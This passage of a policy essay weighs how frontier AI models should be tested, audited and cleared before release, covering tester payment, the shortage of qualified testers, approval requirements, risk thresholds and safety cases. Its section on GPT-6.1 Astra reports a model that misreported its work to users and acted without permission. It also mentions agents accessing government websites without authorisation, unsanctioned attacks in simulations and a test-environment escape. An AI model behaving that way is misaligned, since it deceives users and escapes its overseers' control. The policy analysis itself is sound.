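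Customers would also pay for the wrong tests. A bank has more reason to pay to find out whether a model makes mistakes with its accounts than whether a stranger could use the model to design a pathogen. Weil points out that UL's mark works partly because the people who buy a heater are the ones it might burn. Much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who had bought nothing from the developer.

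Investors have mixed motives too. A shareholder wants to know about a flaw that could ruin the company, but may not want it made public before a profitable launch. Investors who paid for credit ratings sometimes benefited from generous ratings.

Large buyers can solve part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with especially strict terms in fields such as health and defence. A defence ministry alone buys enough to justify the cost of an audit, and it cares about some of the catastrophic risks that ordinary customers ignore. But the requirement would apply only to developers that want to sell to the government.

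### The designs compared

| Design | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who sees the result first | Pressure it reduces | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client payment under rules | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer | Side business and long dependence on one client | Shopping, unconscious bias |
| Levy and assignment | Public body | All developers, through a fund | Public body, if the law says so | Shopping, fear of dismissal | Influence over the fund, weak reward for good work |
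| Government testers | Government | Taxpayers | Government | All pressure from fees | Political pressure, and dependence on access if testing is voluntary |
| Licensed competing verifiers | Developer, from a licensed pool | Developer | Both at once under the FRONTIER Act | Incompetence, hidden results | Shopping within the pool, fear of losing the client |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, from premiums | Insurer | Leniency about losses the insurer must pay | Neglect of extreme losses, underpricing to win clients |
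| Customers or investors | Those who subscribe | Those who subscribe | Those who subscribe | Developer's control over fees | Free-riding, neglect of harm to outsiders |

Assigning testers to developers and paying them from a levy would deal with most of the conflicts of interest seen in ratings and pollution audits, and it would cost developers little. It would also work alongside government testing, since the body that assigns testers could repeat some of their work. Insurance is a useful addition for moderate losses, but a poor substitute for either this arrangement or government testing.

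### Too few qualified testers

All six designs draw on the same few hundred people who test frontier models full time. Stan reports that six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, so demand for testers is about to rise sharply. Both ARI and Anthropic accept that a mature market of private evaluators does not yet exist.

An audit of a whole company also needs a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team must match the developer's own team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing roles (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). ARI's system of paired verifiers would also need many people. With six developers, five areas of risk and two verifiers for each area at each developer, every round would involve 60 examinations. If each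 examination took five people three months, and all ran at once, a round would occupy 300 people, roughly the whole field, for those three months.

Rules that protect independence make the shortage worse. A two-year cooling-off period keeps out the people who left a developer most recently and know its systems best. The field is also close-knit. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. A strict rule on family ties would exclude some capable investigators, but without one, reports will be open to the objection that the investigators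 are too close to the companies.

New entrants could ease the shortage of testers. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals have the skills, but they might exaggerate each other's faults or quietly agree to overlook them. Interface, a European think tank, wants the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors, and wants public grants and competitions to increase their number. But training people will take longer than passing a law, and pressure to fill the gap quickly could let in firms that can do little more than run standard tests.

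ARI would therefore hand examinations to private verifiers only in areas where officials certify that there are enough accredited ones. That seems wise, because assigning verifiers can't achieve much when there are few to choose from. In a field such as biological weapons, where very few teams can do the work, a random draw may well select the same firm the developer would have chosen.

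## Should a model's release depend on an outside certificate?

A shortage of testers would do the most harm under an approval requirement, because every new model would have to wait for a tester to clear it. No American law requires such approval, and China requires it only for services open to the public. Much of the dispute is about what should happen when tests can't establish whether a model is safe. An approval requirement would keep the model off the market, while most other rules let the developer decide whether to release it.

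### Positions in 2026

In the journal *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

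Other supporters of regulation are less specific about who would clear a model. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups call for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has a bill for tests before release, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal testing programme because "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

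Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October for federal standards, continuous testing by government and third parties, and independent audits. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who would have national security experts run weapons tests and outside specialists test for deception. The plan does not yet settle what would happen to a developer that failed.

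House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks AI companies can "self-police" and fears that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and says the government already has enough power over the companies. Roll Call reported both men's views in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

In practice, the Trump administration has intervened with developers. In August it announced that it had finished a framework for overseeing frontier models, but did not disclose the contents. Fortune (2026) reports that five Democratic senators complained of an "unpredictable approach" and cited a June export-control directive. If ARI is right that officials regularly block releases on unspecified criteria, American developers already face something like an approval requirement, but without published rules or an obvious way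 to appeal.

### Why a developer might release too early

Developers would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn its developer an extra $3 billion but carries a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion, which is less than it would earn by releasing the model. Its managers may refuse anyway, since they would have to live through the disaster too, but other people have no way to make sure that they do.

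Competition adds to the pressure to release early. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). Each developer might prefer to wait if the others did, but might release early for fear that they won't. A rule that applied to all of them would reduce that fear. This may be one reason why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other industry leaders have called for a general slowdown, although any of them could slow down alone.

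Supporters also point out that drugs and aircraft need clearance before sale. The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1960 its American distributor applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where Frances Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. She had no proof that the drug harmed babies, and if the law had required proof before she could withhold approval, the drug would probably have gone on sale in the United States.

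Drug approval is an imperfect comparison because the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease and dose, while a frontier model has no single use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which no government ever approved as a whole. But an approval requirement for AI could cover a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave everything else to ordinary law.

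### Objections to an approval requirement

The most serious objection is that the tests are too weak for an honest tester to certify safety in most cases. The government would then have to block nearly every advanced model or lower the standard to something testers can establish, such as finding no evidence of a particular danger after 20 days of work. It would probably lower the standard, and the certificate would mean much less than the public assumed.

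Weak tests can still be worth using. In the earlier illustrative calculation, where 10% of models are unsafe, a strict tester stops 80 unsafe models out of 1,000 and holds up 45 safe ones. If only 1% are unsafe, the same tester stops eight and holds up about 50. That is about six safe models delayed for each unsafe one stopped, and preventing one catastrophe could easily justify that delay. But nobody knows what share of models are unsafe, and all 1,000 would have to wait for their results.

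A certificate may also create false confidence. Desai worries that readers will take a narrow report under the White House Accord for a general endorsement. That worry applies even more strongly to an official clearance. This mistake would do the most damage if the developer's own staff became less careful or courts treated the certificate as a defence. A law can reduce both dangers by requiring certificates to list what nobody tested and by leaving developers liable. Without certificates, the public mostly has to rely on the developer's word, which can also create false confidence.

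Delaying a model's release can do harm that is easy to overlook. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), describes a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen important systems before attackers have equally good tools. Holding back a model that finds security flaws would waste some of that time. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a stricter American drug law had sharply reduced the number of new medicines. People harmed by a product's late arrival seldom know it, while everyone notices a disaster, so officials have more reason to fear a wrong approval than a wrong refusal. A fixed deadline for the reviewer would limit the delay, though a short one would lead to the kind of hurried tests that evaluators already complain about.

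Johnson's concern about China applies less to a short review than to a moratorium. A 30-day wait delays each release by a month but doesn't have to slow research, because the developer can keep working on the next model. A rule about sales in the United States can also apply to Chinese models sold there. However, because work can continue during the review, the rule doesn't address dangers inside the company, and developers might keep their best models in-house for longer to avoid the review. In its letter, ARI therefore also asks for examination before internal use.

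Open-weight models are harder to deal with. Lehane expects them to get increasingly close to today's frontier. Once a developer abroad has published a model's weights, an American approval requirement can't stop people from downloading them. The requirement could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability, which is useful if somebody uses the time to prepare.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a broad range of defences centred on society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence today. For example, companies that make DNA to order can stop some attackers by screening for dangerous sequences, whichever model the attackers used. A government therefore shouldn't devote all its effort to release decisions. Testing is still useful because such defences take years to build and will have gaps.

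The last objection is that large firms may benefit from the burden of compliance. At a Senate hearing, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, warned of heavy compliance costs for startups, and IAPP describes him as hostile even to testing regimes. But he also recently said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety. Lehane wants compulsory rules for only the few companies at the frontier, and says the rules should not entrench incumbents. OpenAI is one of those incumbents, so its support for regulation could reflect real concern, an interest in rules it can easily afford, or both.

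A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit, but a three-month delay could ruin one that depends on its investors' money. The FRONTIER Act spares such companies its strictest tier, which applies only above $5 billion in revenue. That threshold also exempts a well-funded newcomer with a dangerous model and few customers. A threshold based on a model's measured abilities would cover that newcomer, but it would also reduce competition somewhat.

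### How much confidence is enough?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the reviewer's verdict can depend entirely on a guess about probability. If a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster, a reviewer who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% would pass it, and one who puts it at 1% would fail it. There may be no data to show which reviewer is right.

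The bill's definition also refers to the model's benefits in general, rather than the benefits of releasing it now. If a safer version could go on sale two months later, releasing the riskier one today gives people only two extra months of use. A reviewer who counts all the benefits over the model's lifetime could justify far too much risk.

Aviation regulators start from a limit on risk that doesn't rise with an aircraft's usefulness. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the plane should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which is about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 potential failures this serious, so they set the limit for each at one in a billion.

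Nobody can test an aircraft long enough to confirm directly that its failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule described earlier, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single plane. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Engineers don't estimate software errors this way. Regulators instead require software to be developed and checked more rigorously when its failure would be worse.

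Drug regulators use a standard closer to the FRONTIER Act's, since they weigh benefits against risks, but they have trial results to weigh. The FDA has traditionally wanted two controlled trials that show a drug works. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1-in-1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in both. Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. This is one reason regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, because a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

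People who take a drug bear its risks, but they also get most of its benefit and can usually refuse it. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped cause may never have used the model.

Frontier AI has no comparable failure data. If a government wanted the chance of catastrophe to be below 1 in 10,000 per model per year, showing this from experience would take 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. With a dozen frontier models on sale at any time, that would take 2,500 years, and developers replace their models within months. Researchers also cannot run a controlled trial by releasing a model in half the world's countries and comparing the number of catastrophes.

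AI safeguards also lack the independent parts that make the aviation calculation possible. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. But if half the attacks that beat the first filter also beat the second, 1 in 200 does. The filters may share training data or even an underlying model, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and attackers will look for mistakes that both filters make.

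A certificate that states a probability of catastrophe would seem more precise than it is. A better standard would, like the one for aircraft software, require stricter checks where a failure would be worse. It could specify what access and computing budget testers must have, how many hours experts must spend attacking the model, and which results would stop a release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In-house tests can stop a release even when no approval is required. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare step for a major developer.

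The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

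Developers have advantages in finding this kind of problem. They can run the same tests on the old and new versions, follow up an odd result for as long as they like, and change the model. An outside tester with access to only one version for ten days might well have missed it. A developer can also act on a vague worry, whereas a regulator usually has to cite a rule to refuse a certificate.

The decision was apparently costly to OpenAI, which makes it more credible. Jackson reports that it became public the day before the company's annual conference for software developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt but doubts that it was one, partly because investors seem to be reacting badly to news about safety. Outside pressure may still have contributed. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents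 had accessed government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at the White House the next day.

Jain identified the two problems, but outsiders could not use the explanation to check how serious they were, how OpenAI had measured them or where the bar was. They also could not tell whether the bar was a fixed limit or a comparison with the previous model. Under a comparison, a new model could pass by being no worse than a bad predecessor. This is a practical concern because the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported the same day that it had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

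Outsiders also could not verify what would happen to the shelved model. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions and work on the failings. Jackson objects that the public has to take OpenAI's word that it will do this, and do it without another escape from its test environments. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so the public may have less evidence about a shelved model than about a released one.

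OpenAI's decision is also weak evidence of what other developers would do. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices exceed current legal requirements, but a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive. An approval requirement would matter most for a developer that had found the same problems and wanted to launch anyway.

### Alternatives and combinations

The main alternatives treat inconclusive evidence very differently.

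| Approach | When it takes effect | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Approval requirement | Before release | The model waits |
| Safety case | Before release or a major change | The model waits, if the developer must convince a regulator |
| Staged release | As access widens | Access stays limited |
| Government power to block or suspend | Before or after release | The release usually goes ahead |
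| Liability | After harm, though the threat acts earlier | The developer decides and takes the legal risk |
| Monitoring | After release | People use the model while the developer watches for trouble |

A safety case is a structured argument by the developer, which outsiders then try to refute. It starts with a claim, such as that releasing a model will not noticeably increase the danger of a chemical attack. The developer divides this into smaller claims: the model's safeguards stop dangerous requests, monitoring catches most attempts that get through, and staff can close an attacker's account in time. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. In the nerve-agent example, the engineer's wording would refute the claim about safeguards, and the developer would have to repair them or show that monitoring and account closure are enough.

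Safety cases suit AI because they don't depend on a long record of failures, and they expose assumptions that a list of test scores can hide. Britain adopted them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can become a formality. After a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and criticised the company that, as independent adviser, should have caught them. A safety case for AI would need reviewers who benefit from finding its mistakes, and the developer shouldn't choose them.

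Under staged release, the developer starts with a small group of vetted users and widens access only if agreed conditions hold. If a certain failure doesn't occur in 10,000 closely watched uses, its rate is probably below 0.03%. Staged release would uncover common problems, and it could give defenders early access to a model. It is much less useful for assessing misuse, because vetted users are unlikely to include people who would try to make a weapon. It also doesn't work for open weights, since anyone who receives them can pass them on.

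A power to block releases puts the burden on the government. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that, under the draft Senate negotiators were discussing in September, officials could stop the release of a model they judged unsafe, and the company could challenge them in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A power to block suits tests that can show danger but not safety, but officials can't use it in time if they first hear of a model on launch day.

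One solution is a waiting period like the one in American merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate further or go to court. A similar rule for AI could require developers to submit their test results and a safety case a month before release. They could release the model at the end of the month unless officials objected. Officials would have time to review the evidence without having to certify that every model was safe, and a shortage of testers would not delay releases indefinitely.

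Liability and monitoring would still have to deal with dangers that everyone missed. The threat of damages gives a developer a reason to keep looking for them after it has satisfied the regulator, although no company could pay for the largest catastrophes. Monitoring can reveal a new kind of attack within days, but this helps only if someone has to act on the findings. Lehane supports a duty to notify organisations promptly when a model breaks through their security during development or testing. The regulator should receive the same notice, so that it can suspend a model or ask for a new safety case.

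For most models, a compulsory test, a month's notice and a power to block release seem better than requiring approval, because testers can't yet certify safety with much confidence. The case for requiring approval is much stronger when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that has already shown a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. Few releases would meet that description, and the developer could not undo publication, so a government could reasonably ask for convincing evidence first.
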